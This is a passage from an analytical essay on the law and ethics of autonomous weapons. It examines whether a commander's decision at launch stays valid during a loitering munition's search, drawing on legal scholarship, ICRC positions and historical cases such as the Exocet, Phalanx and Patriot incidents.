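Brehm deals more directly with assessments that become outdated. From the requirements to take constant care and all feasible precautions, she derives a continuing duty to keep enough control to recognise changed circumstances and adjust the operation in time. In her view, this arguably calls for "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, meaning control that is continuous or at least frequent and periodic. People must also limit each attack in time and space so that such control is possible.

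Brehm draws on Lieblich and Benvenisti, who argue that nobody can determine in advance what will be reasonable or feasible in a given situation, so the law requires people to remain able to change a decision. They consider it unlawful to leave final targeting decisions to a program that nobody can alter in real time. Brehm does not take this to outlaw cruise missiles, provided that people sufficiently limit the time and space in which the missiles operate independently. She also draws on Margulies, who proposes "dynamic diligence", which would combine limits on time and area with frequent checks on the weapon's inputs and outputs, without requiring a person to approve each target.

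In the valley, periodic control might mean that an officer checks the road every ten minutes and can call the munition off. Her assessment would never be more than ten minutes old, instead of up to six hours. But a school bus that entered the valley four minutes after a check would go unnoticed for the next six. Periodic control therefore limits how old an assessment can get, but does not guarantee that it is accurate when the munition strikes. Brehm does not say how frequent the checks must be.

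She also doubts that a target profile can settle in advance what counts as a military objective. In 1956 the ICRC drafted rules that would have listed categories of lawful targets. States rejected such lists in the 1970s and adopted the definition in Article 52(2), which requires people to consider the context. A target profile that covered every bridge would reintroduce such a list in another form.

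Other states and experts reject the duty of continuing supervision. They argue that Article 57 requires only what is feasible at the time of the attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac observe that this leaves open whether "the time" is when somebody activates the weapon or when it reaches the target area. A force that chooses a munition without a radio link makes it impossible to intervene later, and the disagreement is partly about whether the force may use that as an excuse.

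### The case for judging at launch

The argument against requiring accuracy at the moment of impact starts from a principle that even the ICRC accepts, which is that commanders must decide on the basis of information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. Suppose two commanders with equally good information launch identical munitions into identical valleys, with equally good reason to think the roads will stay empty. A bus that neither could have foreseen then appears on one of the roads. If the law required their judgements to be accurate at impact, only one commander would have broken it, though both had done exactly the same thing. Commanders have to decide before launch, so such a rule could not guide them.

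Armed forces have also long used weapons that take effect some time after the decision to use them. Many missiles cannot return or change course after launch, and some states object that a general duty of supervision could make these "fire and forget" weapons unlawful. Anti-vehicle mines can stay active far longer than any loitering munition, and states did not prohibit them when they banned anti-personnel mines.

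States have sometimes written time limits into weapons treaties. The 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines at sea forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 1996 CCW protocol limits how long certain landmines can operate. One could argue that the general law does not require an up-to-date judgement, because these rules would have been unnecessary if it did. This inference is reasonable but not decisive, because states also write specific rules to clarify duties they already have.

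The Protocol also sets no maximum size for an attack. As Article 36 itself accepts, an attack may involve several strikes on several objects, and a commander can legitimately weigh the value of destroying a radar as part of a larger plan. Article 51(4) already makes an attack indiscriminate if she uses a weapon that she cannot direct at a specific target, or whose effects she cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC explains that this rule covers weapons whose effects nobody can control in time or space. A munition that roams a crowded city for a week, attacking whatever looks like a lorry, is therefore unlawful without any new concept of human control.

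These arguments depend on what Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac call an effects-based reading of IHL, under which armed forces may use any combination of people and machines so long as the anticipated or actual effects are lawful. On the competing reading, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Their study finds that IHL does not specify in general how people and machines must divide the work.

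Hua's argument that human control may hinder compliance fits the effects-based reading. Suppose an officer watches the valley on a blurred video feed, while the munition's sensors, much closer to the road, can detect people standing behind a vehicle. If she takes over the decision and orders a strike, she may kill people the munition would not have hit. Some states also argue that automated air defences may sometimes be better placed than people to take precautions.

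The example shows that replacing the machine's judgement with a person's can make things worse, but it does not show that adding a human veto can. If the munition can still hold fire when it detects people, and the officer can only stop a strike, she cannot cause a strike that the munition would have avoided. She might stop a lawful strike, and waiting for her approval might delay a strike until civilians arrive. Hua's objection is therefore strongest against systems that require a slow or poorly informed person to approve every strike, and weakest against an abort switch that causes no delay.

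*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, argues that human control consists of many judgements by developers, commanders and operators. The article explains its author's recent three-part series in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. Developers choose the training data and design the controls. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and can confine it to a certain area, period and type of target. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it when necessary, but they may trust it too much, lose concentration over a long watch, or react too slowly. The article concludes that the limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

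This usefully corrects the idea that control rests entirely with the person at the screen, and it makes limits of time and area more important. But earlier judgements cannot account for later events. A developer who tested the munition two years ago, for example, could not know that the crews in the valley would surrender at four o'clock. The Just Security article itself acknowledges that commanders rarely know fully how the surroundings may change, and it treats stopping an engagement as the operator's own task.

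The opposing case is right that existing law does not always require a judgement that is accurate at the moment of impact. No provision of the Protocol clearly requires one, and the rules on precautions depend on what is feasible. But this doesn't mean that a judgement accurate at launch is enough. A reasonable commander knows that the situation can change during a six-hour search, so the information available to her at noon includes the likelihood of traffic at four. At noon she must have good reason to expect that any strike will be lawful when it happens, and she must stop the attack if she learns otherwise and is able to. The main dispute is whether she must also put herself in a position to learn otherwise. The ICRC's argument about the choice of weapons is a good reason to think she often must, at least when she has a suitable alternative.

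### A tank, a bridge and a soldier

| | Tank | Bridge that troops use for one afternoon | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is a lawful target | Its nature | Its use, or the enemy's intention to use it | Membership of the enemy's forces |
| What would end that status | The attacker's own side captures it | The troops finish crossing or turn back | The soldier surrenders, or wounds leave the soldier defenceless |
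| How quickly this could happen | Usually hours or days | Minutes or hours | Seconds |

The two sides come closest to agreeing about attacks on tanks. Brehm accepts that people can presume that objects with the shape and heat of enemy tanks are lawful targets if the weapon operates for a limited time within a suitably restricted range. The presumption weakens as the time and area grow. On the other side, the legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher see no particular problem with an autonomous attack on a tank formation in a remote desert. But Brehm notes that they too would require a weapon whose area and time of operation can be limited, because few places are always free of civilians.

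A tank's status as a target is stable, but the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage of attacking it can change. A commander's judgement of proportionality can therefore be wrong after ten minutes, even if the judgement that the tank is a lawful target holds for six hours. The crew may also climb out and surrender, which protects them although the tank remains military equipment.

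The bridge is a harder case, because a sensor can detect little about its legal status from its appearance. Suppose that enemy troops are due to cross between one and five o'clock, and that at noon the commander launches a munition that will strike the bridge within the next six hours. At two o'clock the column turns back. The bridge is then civilian again, unless the enemy still plans to use it or it qualifies as a target for some other reason. The munition still strikes it at three, because the bridge looks the same.

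On the opposing view, the commander may have acted lawfully if she had reliable intelligence at noon and no feasible way to learn that the column had turned back. If a scout reported the change at two, she had to cancel the attack if possible. If she couldn't cancel because she had chosen a munition with no radio link, the ICRC would ask whether a different weapon was available. The ICRC would also object to the plan itself. In its view, ensuring that targets are lawful throughout a weapon's operation is difficult or impossible unless they are military by nature, so it recommends a treaty rule restricting autonomous weapons to such targets.

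A narrower target profile would solve part of the problem. If the munition struck only when it detected heavy vehicles on the bridge, an empty bridge would be safe after the column turned back, but civilian lorries might still set it off. A shorter duration would help more. If the commander waited until a drone showed troops on the bridge and then used a munition that searched for two minutes, the column would have little time to leave. A time limit helps most in the case of the bridge, because the bridge stays a lawful target long enough for a short attack.

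Even a two-minute limit may be too long for the soldier. The ICRC notes that surrender takes many forms and that no single sign has an agreed meaning. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others only as a wish to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may move much like one about to shoulder a weapon. A sensor could record similar readings for both, although killing the first would be unlawful.

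The opposing side can reply that human attackers face the same difficulty. A gunner does not break the law if a soldier raises his hands while the shell is already in the air, because Article 41 of the Protocol protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as having surrendered. But the gunner loses the ability to act on a surrender only for the few seconds that the shell is in flight. If nobody supervises an autonomous weapon, no person can recognise a surrender at any point in its operation, so protection depends on whether its software can detect one.

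For this reason the ICRC recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, rather than setting a shorter time limit on their use. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they could be used without a significant risk of violating IHL. It adds that a force that used them in swarms, without any ability to spare people who had surrendered or were wounded, might in some circumstances violate the ban on conducting hostilities so that there are no survivors.

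### When different law applies

The law that governs a strike can also change. IHL's rules on attacks apply to fighting between the parties to an armed conflict. In policing, and in some situations during a war, human rights law permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary against a particular person. Brehm argues that people who use an autonomous weapon must be able to recognise when their control over a place or person makes this stricter law apply. An autonomous gun that guards a base might be switched on during a battle and still be active after the fighting has moved away, when soldiers could arrest an intruder instead.

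Brehm describes a European Court of Human Rights case in which limits on the area did not give enough protection. Turkish security forces had laid mines around their station, fenced the area, put up signs and informed the nearby village. A boy, Erkan Erol, followed his sheep into the minefield, which lay on the village's grazing land, and lost a leg. In 2006 the court found that Turkey had violated his right to life because the authorities had not done enough to keep civilians out. Brehm concludes that outside the conduct of hostilities, a person must be continuously and actively engaged each time a weapon applies force.

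## Why would an outdated decision lose moral weight?

A decision to use force can carry moral weight in two ways. It may justify the harm that follows by giving a good reason for it. It may also make someone answerable for the harm, so that others can fairly ask her for a reason and blame her if she has none.

A change in the situation can remove the justification for a decision while the person who made it remains answerable for the result. Suppose the commander approves the strike at noon because the vehicles in the valley are on their way to attack a bridge. The crews climb out and surrender at four o'clock, and the munition kills them at six. Her reason for the strike does not justify killing people who have surrendered. But she is still answerable for their deaths, because she chose a munition that would search for six hours and knew that crews sometimes surrender.

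A person can be answerable for harm without being at fault. If the munition hits a school bus that nobody could have foreseen, the parents can fairly ask the commander why she launched the weapon. She may be able to justify the launch by what she knew, but that would not be a reason why these children should have died.

Even without a delay between decision and attack, a commander can be fully answerable for an attack that was never justified. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider the weapon to be under her control because it does what she wants for the reasons she has.

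### Foreseeing what one brings about

One argument for requiring an up-to-date decision is that people are normally responsible only for what they could foresee. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report on a meeting with independent experts, applies this to commanders who describe a target rather than name one. On this argument, such a commander does not apply her intent to each specific attack, which weakens her moral responsibility.

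But a person can be responsible for something she could not foresee or prevent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to foresee or prevent his crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice. If the commander knows that she can't tell who will be on the road at six, and launches the munition anyway, her responsibility traces back to the launch. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

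Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this idea into a condition of meaningful human control, which they call tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The condition fails if different people have the two kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a munition's weaknesses well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the munition because they have had too little training. In that case nobody meets the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith.

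Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots whose aircraft steer themselves away from collisions. Before relying on such a system, a pilot should check, or have others check, whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible when the system later prevents him from doing it. A commander who launches a munition without a radio link likewise cannot intervene for as long as it can strike, so she has to consider beforehand what she may want to prevent.

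The argument from foresight is therefore a reason not to launch weapons whose possible strikes nobody understands. Like Article 36's argument from predictability, it does not show that an approval lapses when the situation changes.

### Whether the weapon would have responded

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt it from a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that a person controls her action only if the process that produces it would respond to strong reasons against it. Someone acting under the influence of a powerful drug may cause what happens without having this kind of control.

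The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped the match, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so on Nozick's account she does not know it.

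The munition can succeed by the same kind of luck. Suppose that after six hours it destroys the four vehicles with the same crews inside, and the road is still empty. The commander's reasons still support the strike. But if the munition would also have struck with families walking between the vehicles, its strike did not depend on whether those reasons still held.

Tracking depends on how the munition, together with anyone supervising it, would respond across the situations it might meet, so on this account the fault was already present at launch. Tracking therefore does not quite support the strong claim about control, that approval lapses once something relevant changes.

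Limits on time and area can reduce how often a weapon meets someone it should respond to but can't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. The car may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane and never meets them. Similarly, limiting a munition to a two-minute flight over an empty road can make such an encounter unlikely.

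Tracking also covers a change of plan, which the argument from foresight does not. If headquarters decides to capture the vehicles intact, the people responsible for the munition have new reasons, so it should behave differently.

The condition does not require a recent decision as such. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a person can have control without being close to the effects in space or time. They disagree with the robotics ethicist Peter Asaro and others who require an operator to decide shortly before each attack. A weapon that responded well enough to human reasons could in principle search for six hours and remain under human control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current robots could do this in an unstructured environment without supervision.

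Under this condition, a system need only be responsive enough for its purpose, and people have to decide how responsive that is. They also have to decide whose reasons it must respond to, which may include a designer's or a legislator's as well as the commander's. If responding to a designer's reasons from two years ago is enough, meeting the condition does little to show whether the commander's decision is out of date.

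### What the people harmed are owed

Foresight and tracking both concern the person who uses the weapon, but a further argument concerns the people it hits. On this view, anyone who faces death or injury is owed a human judgement about their actual situation, and a judgement made about the valley at noon does not meet that obligation to the people who are there at six.

The ICRC bases this on the difference between explaining a death and justifying it. The munition may have struck these soldiers because they matched its target profile, but that does not explain why anyone thought it right to attack them in those circumstances. A human attacker can hold fire even if the attack would be lawful, perhaps because the soldiers are retreating and pose little danger, but a munition that matches readings to a profile cannot make that choice.

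Brehm develops the argument in *Targeting people*, a policy note she wrote for Article 36 in November 2019. She objects that nobody considers the potential victim in real time, because the weapon's users have already "factored" that person into a predetermined process. As in her legal study, she objects to people binding their discretion in advance. She quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, who said victims become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

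This argument comes closest to explaining why a decision's age could matter even when the strike is lawful and goes as planned. If the soldiers were owed a judgement about their own situation, they did not get one, even if the commander predicted that situation accurately.

But combatants regularly attack people without giving them this kind of consideration. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it, and few people would say that each shell requires a separate judgement about each soldier. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner at least judges that trench, at that moment. The duty would then be to consider the situation people are in, though not necessarily each person. A commander who launches a two-minute munition at vehicles on her screen seems to meet this more modest duty.

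Neither organisation derives a time limit from dignity. Brehm recommends a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, and the ICRC's 2018 report says that ethical concerns might rule out such weapons. If the objection is that a sensor reading rather than a person determines who dies, a shorter search would not address it. Brehm thinks that many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, but that using such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. The four vehicles in the valley have crews inside, so the distinction between targeting people and objects does not settle that case.

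She also warns in her note about making surroundings predictable by having troops clear everyone out of an area before releasing a weapon. Anyone who stays may then have to prove they are not a target, when the burden of proof should be on the attacker. A shepherd who never heard the order to leave would be in this position, and the commander's prediction that the area is empty would make the shepherd less safe.

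### Decisions made to bind the future

One argument against the condition is that people constantly make decisions meant to survive a change of circumstances. A promise to help a friend move house still binds if the weather turns bad. A soldier follows standing orders written by an officer who has since left. A patient can refuse a treatment in writing, and doctors follow her wishes after she has lost the capacity to decide. If every relevant change cancelled a decision, none of these practices would work.

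People also have good reasons to decide early. The commander may be rested and have a lawyer beside her at noon but be exhausted and looking at a blurred picture at six, so her earlier decision could well be the better one.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, applies the medical practice to weapons. Some autonomous systems act too fast for people to follow, and others do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. Devitt proposes that commanders authorise the behaviour of such systems beforehand in an "advance control directive". A team including lawyers and technical experts would first rehearse possible situations in simulation, slowing fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person could think about each decision. Devitt holds that where a use of autonomous weapons is justified, a directive should set out why, but does not endorse any particular use.

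She notes that people readily feel responsible across long periods. Someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later.

Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive but does not write one out. The following entries are invented for one of her examples of a less controversial use, a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship.

| Content | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Runs for 12 hours; recognises ships by sound; has no radio contact under water |
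| Operational context | A naval zone 30 km across, closed to civilian ships |
| Authorised mission | Disable one frigate of a named class |
| Legal framework | Law of naval warfare and the national rules of engagement |
| Commander's goals and risk preferences | Keep the frigate away from a convoy; miss it rather than hit another ship |
| Lines of responsibility | The manufacturer for the recognition software; the commander for the target, zone and hours |
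| Safety procedures | Shut down at 18.00, at the edge of the zone, or if another ship is within 1 km of the frigate |
| Damage and retrieval | Disarm and sink if damaged |
| Records | Release a floating recorder before striking |

The directive authorises one strike on one kind of ship between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. It excludes other ships, other waters and any strike close to a third vessel. The commander has considered civilian shipping and provided for it.

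At two in the afternoon a ferry strays into the zone and sinks. The frigate stops and takes a hundred survivors aboard. The torpedo detects the right class of ship inside the zone, with no other vessel within a kilometre because the ferry has sunk, so its instructions allow it to strike. The commander's stated goal gives her a reason to hold fire, since a frigate busy with a rescue is not approaching the convoy. But the torpedo can't infer this from her goal or detect who is on board.

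A submarine captain with the same written orders could look through the periscope and wait. Devitt observes that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while orders to machines have to spell out many more options. She adds that the machine cannot change its mind or depart from what the directive authorises. It would therefore follow the plan even though the survivors need somebody who can depart from it.

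The commander could add a rule against striking a stationary frigate, but only if she had thought of something like the rescue. She could instead set the torpedo to hold fire whenever the situation differs from those in the directive. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what it senses with the planned scenarios. But such a rule catches only differences that the sensors register, and if it covered every small difference, the torpedo would hardly ever fire. Authorising one hour instead of twelve is more dependable because it leaves less time for events she has not imagined.

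Medicine has had similar trouble with unforeseen cases. Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but that much of the evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and it is hard to discuss every way it might change. Devitt warns armed forces to take these mixed results seriously.

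A medical directive differs from a military one in a more basic way, because a patient decides about her own body, while a commander authorises harm to other people who have not consented. Devitt answers a related objection by saying that commanders also run a risk, since they may suffer moral injury if the weapon does something terrible. That risk may make commanders careful, but it does not mean that the people harmed have consented.

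Promises are a poor model for a similar reason. A promise is binding because another person has a claim to what was promised. Nobody has a claim to the torpedo strike, so the commander wrongs no one on the frigate by calling it off. Even a promise may be broken in an emergency, and a friend would excuse someone who missed the house move to help at an accident.

These practices show that a decision can keep its authority for a long time. A directive also makes it clearer who is answerable, since it records who authorised what and which dangers they had considered. But it cannot justify a strike on the survivors, because none of the reasons written in it applies to them.

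### A shell in flight and a weapon that searches

Anyone who requires a decision to be up to date has to explain why artillery is acceptable. A shell may be in the air for thirty seconds, during which the gunner can't respond to a child who runs into the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would rule out shells too if it required a response to every change.

The difference might lie only in the amount of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each minute brings a 1 per cent chance of a change that would make the strike wrong. The chance is then about 0.5 per cent for the shell, 2 per cent for a two-minute search, 10 per cent for ten minutes and 97 per cent for six hours. The ICRC similarly compares a ten-minute flight with a two-day loiter, though without estimating the risk. The risk grows with time, but these numbers do not identify a point at which one kind of act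 becomes another.

But the shell and the searching munition differ in more than flight time. The ICRC notes that a cruise missile may also fly for a long time, but towards a specific target that a person has chosen.

| | Seconds or minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person has chosen the target | Artillery shell | Cruise missile flying to a distant building |
| The weapon strikes what fits a profile | Two-minute search over the four vehicles | Six-hour search over the valley |

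From left to right, the decision gets older and the risk that it no longer fits the circumstances increases. From top to bottom, who or what settles the exact target changes, which looks more like a difference of kind. The two interact because a longer search brings more objects within the weapon's reach, whereas a longer flight does not give the cruise missile a new building to attack.

A commander can keep the search short enough that only the vehicles she has seen can match the profile. This will not satisfy people who object in principle to a sensor determining who dies. For everyone else, it makes the two-minute search morally similar to the shell, and the remaining difference is the risk accepted.

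Whether a risk is avoidable and reasonable matters as well as its size. The gunner can't use artillery without accepting the thirty seconds. The commander in the valley may be able to wait for better information, launch later or choose a munition with a radio link, so part of her ignorance is her own choice. The ICRC also reports an argument that imposing an unreasonable risk is itself a wrong, even if no harm results. On that view, a commander who releases a six-hour munition without good reason wrongs the villagers even if they all stay at home that day.

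### Can anyone have this kind of control?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can keep meaningful control over such weapons, especially those that use AI. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC blog, 2018), she argues that technology shapes people's aims and how they make decisions, although people like to think of it as a tool that serves those aims.

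Schwarz identifies three obstacles. People working with computers tend to reason automatically, ignoring doubts and contrary evidence, and more so as systems become faster. AI takes in only what someone can turn into data, and may process it in ways that even its engineers can't follow. Finally, speed leaves people no time to intervene. Ship defences such as Phalanx and SeaRAM, for example, detect, evaluate and respond within seconds.

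Defenders of limits on time and area can start from Schwarz's concessions that training and experience with a particular system might overcome some of the mental shortcuts, and that AI is likely to do better in closed settings whose features are easy to measure. The limits are partly an attempt to create such settings, which is easier at sea than in a town.

Defenders can reply to her point about speed that an operator need not exercise control seconds before the strike. The operator of a ship's guns exercises it when she decides whether to switch them on and where they may fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support this reply in principle, but they doubt that commanders now understand the weapons well enough. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether civilians may be present,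 whether the enemy could take over the software and whether the general's staff could switch the drone off at once. The general may be unable to consider all this even if an official procedure requires it.

If the decision is made earlier, the problem that Schwarz describes may occur earlier too, because a team that writes a directive from computer simulations could trust them as uncritically as an operator trusts a screen. Shorter time limits won't prevent this, and they can make supervision harder. A two-minute search keeps the commander's assessment current, but it leaves an officer at most two minutes to notice a mistake and stop it.

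If nobody can have meaningful control over a particular weapon, a supporter of the condition can conclude that nobody should use it. Schwarz's doubts would then strengthen the case for a ban, and she thinks the concept is valuable for making law. But she warns that a force might satisfy the legal definition while its commanders gradually stop making moral judgements. Supporters have no ready answer, because a directive or a time limit shows what a commander authorised, but not how seriously the commander thought about the people the weapon might kill.

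## How do weapons in use keep the human judgement up to date, and where do they fail?

Boulanin and colleagues sorted safeguards by what they act on. One can also sort weapons already in use by what keeps the commander's assessment accurate: a short interval before the strike, someone watching a small area, a supervisor who can call off the strike, or the weapon's expiry.

### A short interval

The Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, flies towards the expected position of a ship, switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight and homes on a ship it finds there. The air-launched version has a published range of up to about 70 kilometres and flies at roughly 300 metres a second, so its longest flight takes just under four minutes. A warship at 30 knots covers less than four kilometres in that time. Nobody can recall the missile after launch, but little is likely to change before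 it arrives.

A flight of only a few minutes keeps the crew's assessment recent, but that doesn't help if they never knew which ships were there. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocets at British ships they knew only as radar contacts. The British released chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar, and at least one missile then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British force. Twelve men died. Her cargo probably made her a lawful target, but the pilots had not chosen her.

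### A small area that somebody watches

A ship's Phalanx gun may stay in automatic mode for hours after the decision to switch it on, much longer than an Exocet's flight. But it can hit an incoming missile only within about one and a half kilometres of the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in five seconds, too little time for anyone to approve each burst. The crew keep their assessment accurate by watching the sea and sky around the ship, and can switch automatic mode off before a friendly helicopter comes close.

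A gun's rounds can land beyond the area in which it finds its targets. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away. A frigate's crew can see a battleship on radar long before the gun fires, but a burst is over in seconds, so this helps only if they have already blocked the gun from firing in that direction.

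On land there are usually more people under the line of fire. The version of Phalanx that protects bases against rockets and mortar shells fires rounds that explode in the air if they miss, so that fewer fall on houses.

### Nine hours over a district

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy family of loitering munitions, some of which can work without supervision. The Harpy NG detects enemy radars and dives on one whose signal fits its target profile. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes an article by Shelby Smith, which says that such munitions hover over an area a person has designated and that the Harpy NG can fly for up to nine hours. Those hours include the flight to the area, so a munition that takes an hour to get there can search for at most eight.

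Smith suggested that loitering munitions might be a model for later weapons, because limits on their range provide some control without anyone having to monitor them. But those limits don't keep the commander's judgement up to date during a long flight. Suppose a commander launches a Harpy NG at eight in the morning to protect an air raid, and confines it to a district 20 kilometres across. The enemy keeps its radar switched off until four in the afternoon, eight hours after the launch.

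When the radar comes on, the signal that triggers the munition is also fresh evidence that a radar is operating in the district. It updates that part of the assessment in a way that the sight of a bridge could not. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar, which its crew may have parked beside a clinic at noon. The raid that gave the strike most of its military value ended hours ago. The limit on range keeps the munition out of the next district, but it doesn't protect a clinic beside the radar or prevent a strike that has lost most of its value.

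The Harop, which is related to the Harpy, carries a camera and a data link, so its operator can look at the target area, choose a target and break off an attack. At four o'clock she might see the clinic and hold fire.

### When supervision renews a judgement

A data link keeps human judgement up to date only if the supervisor receives new information about the context, has time to assess it, and can act on her conclusion before the weapon strikes. These requirements follow from the questions that Article 36 proposed to weapon reviewers in 2017. If any of them is not met, the strike still rests on the approval the commander gave at launch.

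The commander needs information about the surroundings as well as the munition. If the target is a radar near a clinic, a display that gives only the munition's battery level, its position and a message that it has found a target doesn't show the clinic. A sharp close-up of the radar may not show it either, if the camera's view is narrow. The advocacy group Article 36 wanted reviewers to consider a weapon's reports together with whatever else the commander can find out. A scout with a radio, for example, may know more about the street than the munition's camera shows.

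**A lost link** deprives the operator of information and the ability to act at the same time. Depending on what designers or users chose earlier, the munition might then abandon the attack, circle until the link returns, or carry on alone. Abandoning the attack stays within the limits of the human judgement, but it wastes munitions and gives an enemy a reason to jam the link. If the munition carries on, it is no longer supervised. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, its security service said that some drones had lost their signal and completed their missions with AI along preplanned routes. The loss of supervision may have mattered little there, because bombers parked on an airfield are unusually stable targets, but it would matter more on a road.

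**Many simultaneous weapons** leave an officer less time to assess each one. Suppose each munition needs thirty seconds of her attention every ten minutes. Ten munitions then take up half of her time, and twenty take up all of it. Because the requests come irregularly, some will have to wait even when she supervises well under twenty. These delays lead to missed targets if the munitions need her approval to strike, and to unreviewed strikes if they go ahead unless she objects.

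An operator can run out of time with just two munitions. If a dive lasts twenty seconds and she needs fifteen to recognise a problem and send an order, she can stop one dive but not two that begin together, unless she treats them as a single decision.

**Deference to the machine** can make human supervision fail even when the link works and there is some time to decide. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the symbol on the battery's screen indicated a radar-homing missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft had not answered the electronic request for identification, and the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on identifying false alarms.

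The crew's deference to the machine only partly explains the deaths, since the missing answer seemed to confirm what was on the screen. But the crew could have held fire, and they used the minute they had to accept the machine's classification. To renew a judgement, a supervisor needs some basis for doubting the display, such as a second sensor or a telephone line to someone who knows which aircraft are returning.

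### Weapons that expire, and mines that don't

The American RAAM system scatters anti-vehicle mines from artillery shells, nine to a shell. The mines react to the magnetic disturbance of a vehicle passing over them. One version self-destructs within four hours and another within 48. According to a US Army manual on mine warfare, the mines begin to self-destruct at 80 per cent of the stated time, which is after three hours and twelve minutes for the four-hour version.

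An expiry time limits how old the human judgement behind a weapon can get, but it does not update that judgement while the weapon is active. A mine will react to an ambulance in its third hour as readily as it would have reacted to a tank in its first minute. A short limit still helps, because four hours of traffic are far easier to foresee than two days of it.

Timers can fail as well. Twenty-four shells scatter 216 mines, and if one timer in a hundred fails, about two live mines will remain on the road. A self-deactivating mine has a second safeguard. Its fuze stops working when the battery runs down, so the mine no longer reacts to vehicles, although the explosive is still there.

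None of these safeguards applies to a mine such as the Soviet-designed TM-62, which both sides have used in Ukraine. It holds about 7.5 kilograms of explosive and goes off under a load of roughly 150 kilograms or more. It has no timer or data link, and once the soldiers who laid it have moved on, probably nobody is watching it. It operates only on the spot where it lies, but this small area does not make up for the unlimited time, because a road that carried enemy armour when the soldiers laid the mine may carry farmers to market twenty years later.

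| Weapon | Duration | Area of operation | Surroundings | Human intervention after launch or activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exocet, air-launched | Under four minutes | Sea around the ship's expected position, up to about 70 km away | Other ships and decoys may be near | None |
| Phalanx | Hours in automatic mode; seconds for each burst | About 1.5 km around the ship, though rounds travel further | Sea and sky that the crew watch | The crew can switch it off, but rarely in time to stop a burst |
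| Harpy NG | Up to nine hours in the air | A district that a person designates | Radars and civilians can move | Can operate without monitoring |
| Harop | Hours | A district within reach of the data link | As for the Harpy NG, but partly visible on camera | The operator can choose a target or break off, while the link holds |
| RAAM | Up to four or 48 hours | Ground on which the shells scatter the mines | Any vehicle that passes | None |
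| TM-62 | No limit | One spot | Any vehicle that is heavy enough | None, unless somebody finds and clears it |

### Whose assessment has to stay accurate

In these examples one commander or operator knows everything that matters. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces plan attacks, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that targeting is instead a process spread over many people. Analysts identify a possible target, planners choose a weapon and estimate its effects, lawyers advise, a commander approves, and a pilot may then release a bomb on coordinates without seeing what is there. Anyone who looks for human control only at the moment of release will miss most of it, and may also overestimate what the pilot knows.

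Britain took a similar view in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes. It said that human control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards across a weapon's development and use, and that focusing on the selection and attack of targets was too narrow.

If many people share the assessment, its parts can become outdated at different speeds. An analyst's finding that a vehicle belongs to the enemy may hold for days. A planner's estimate of how far the blast will reach holds as long as the warhead stays the same. An observer's report that the road is empty may be good for only a few minutes. Making all of them repeat their work before each strike would be pointless, but somebody needs to check the road again, and the result has to reach a person who can stop the weapon.

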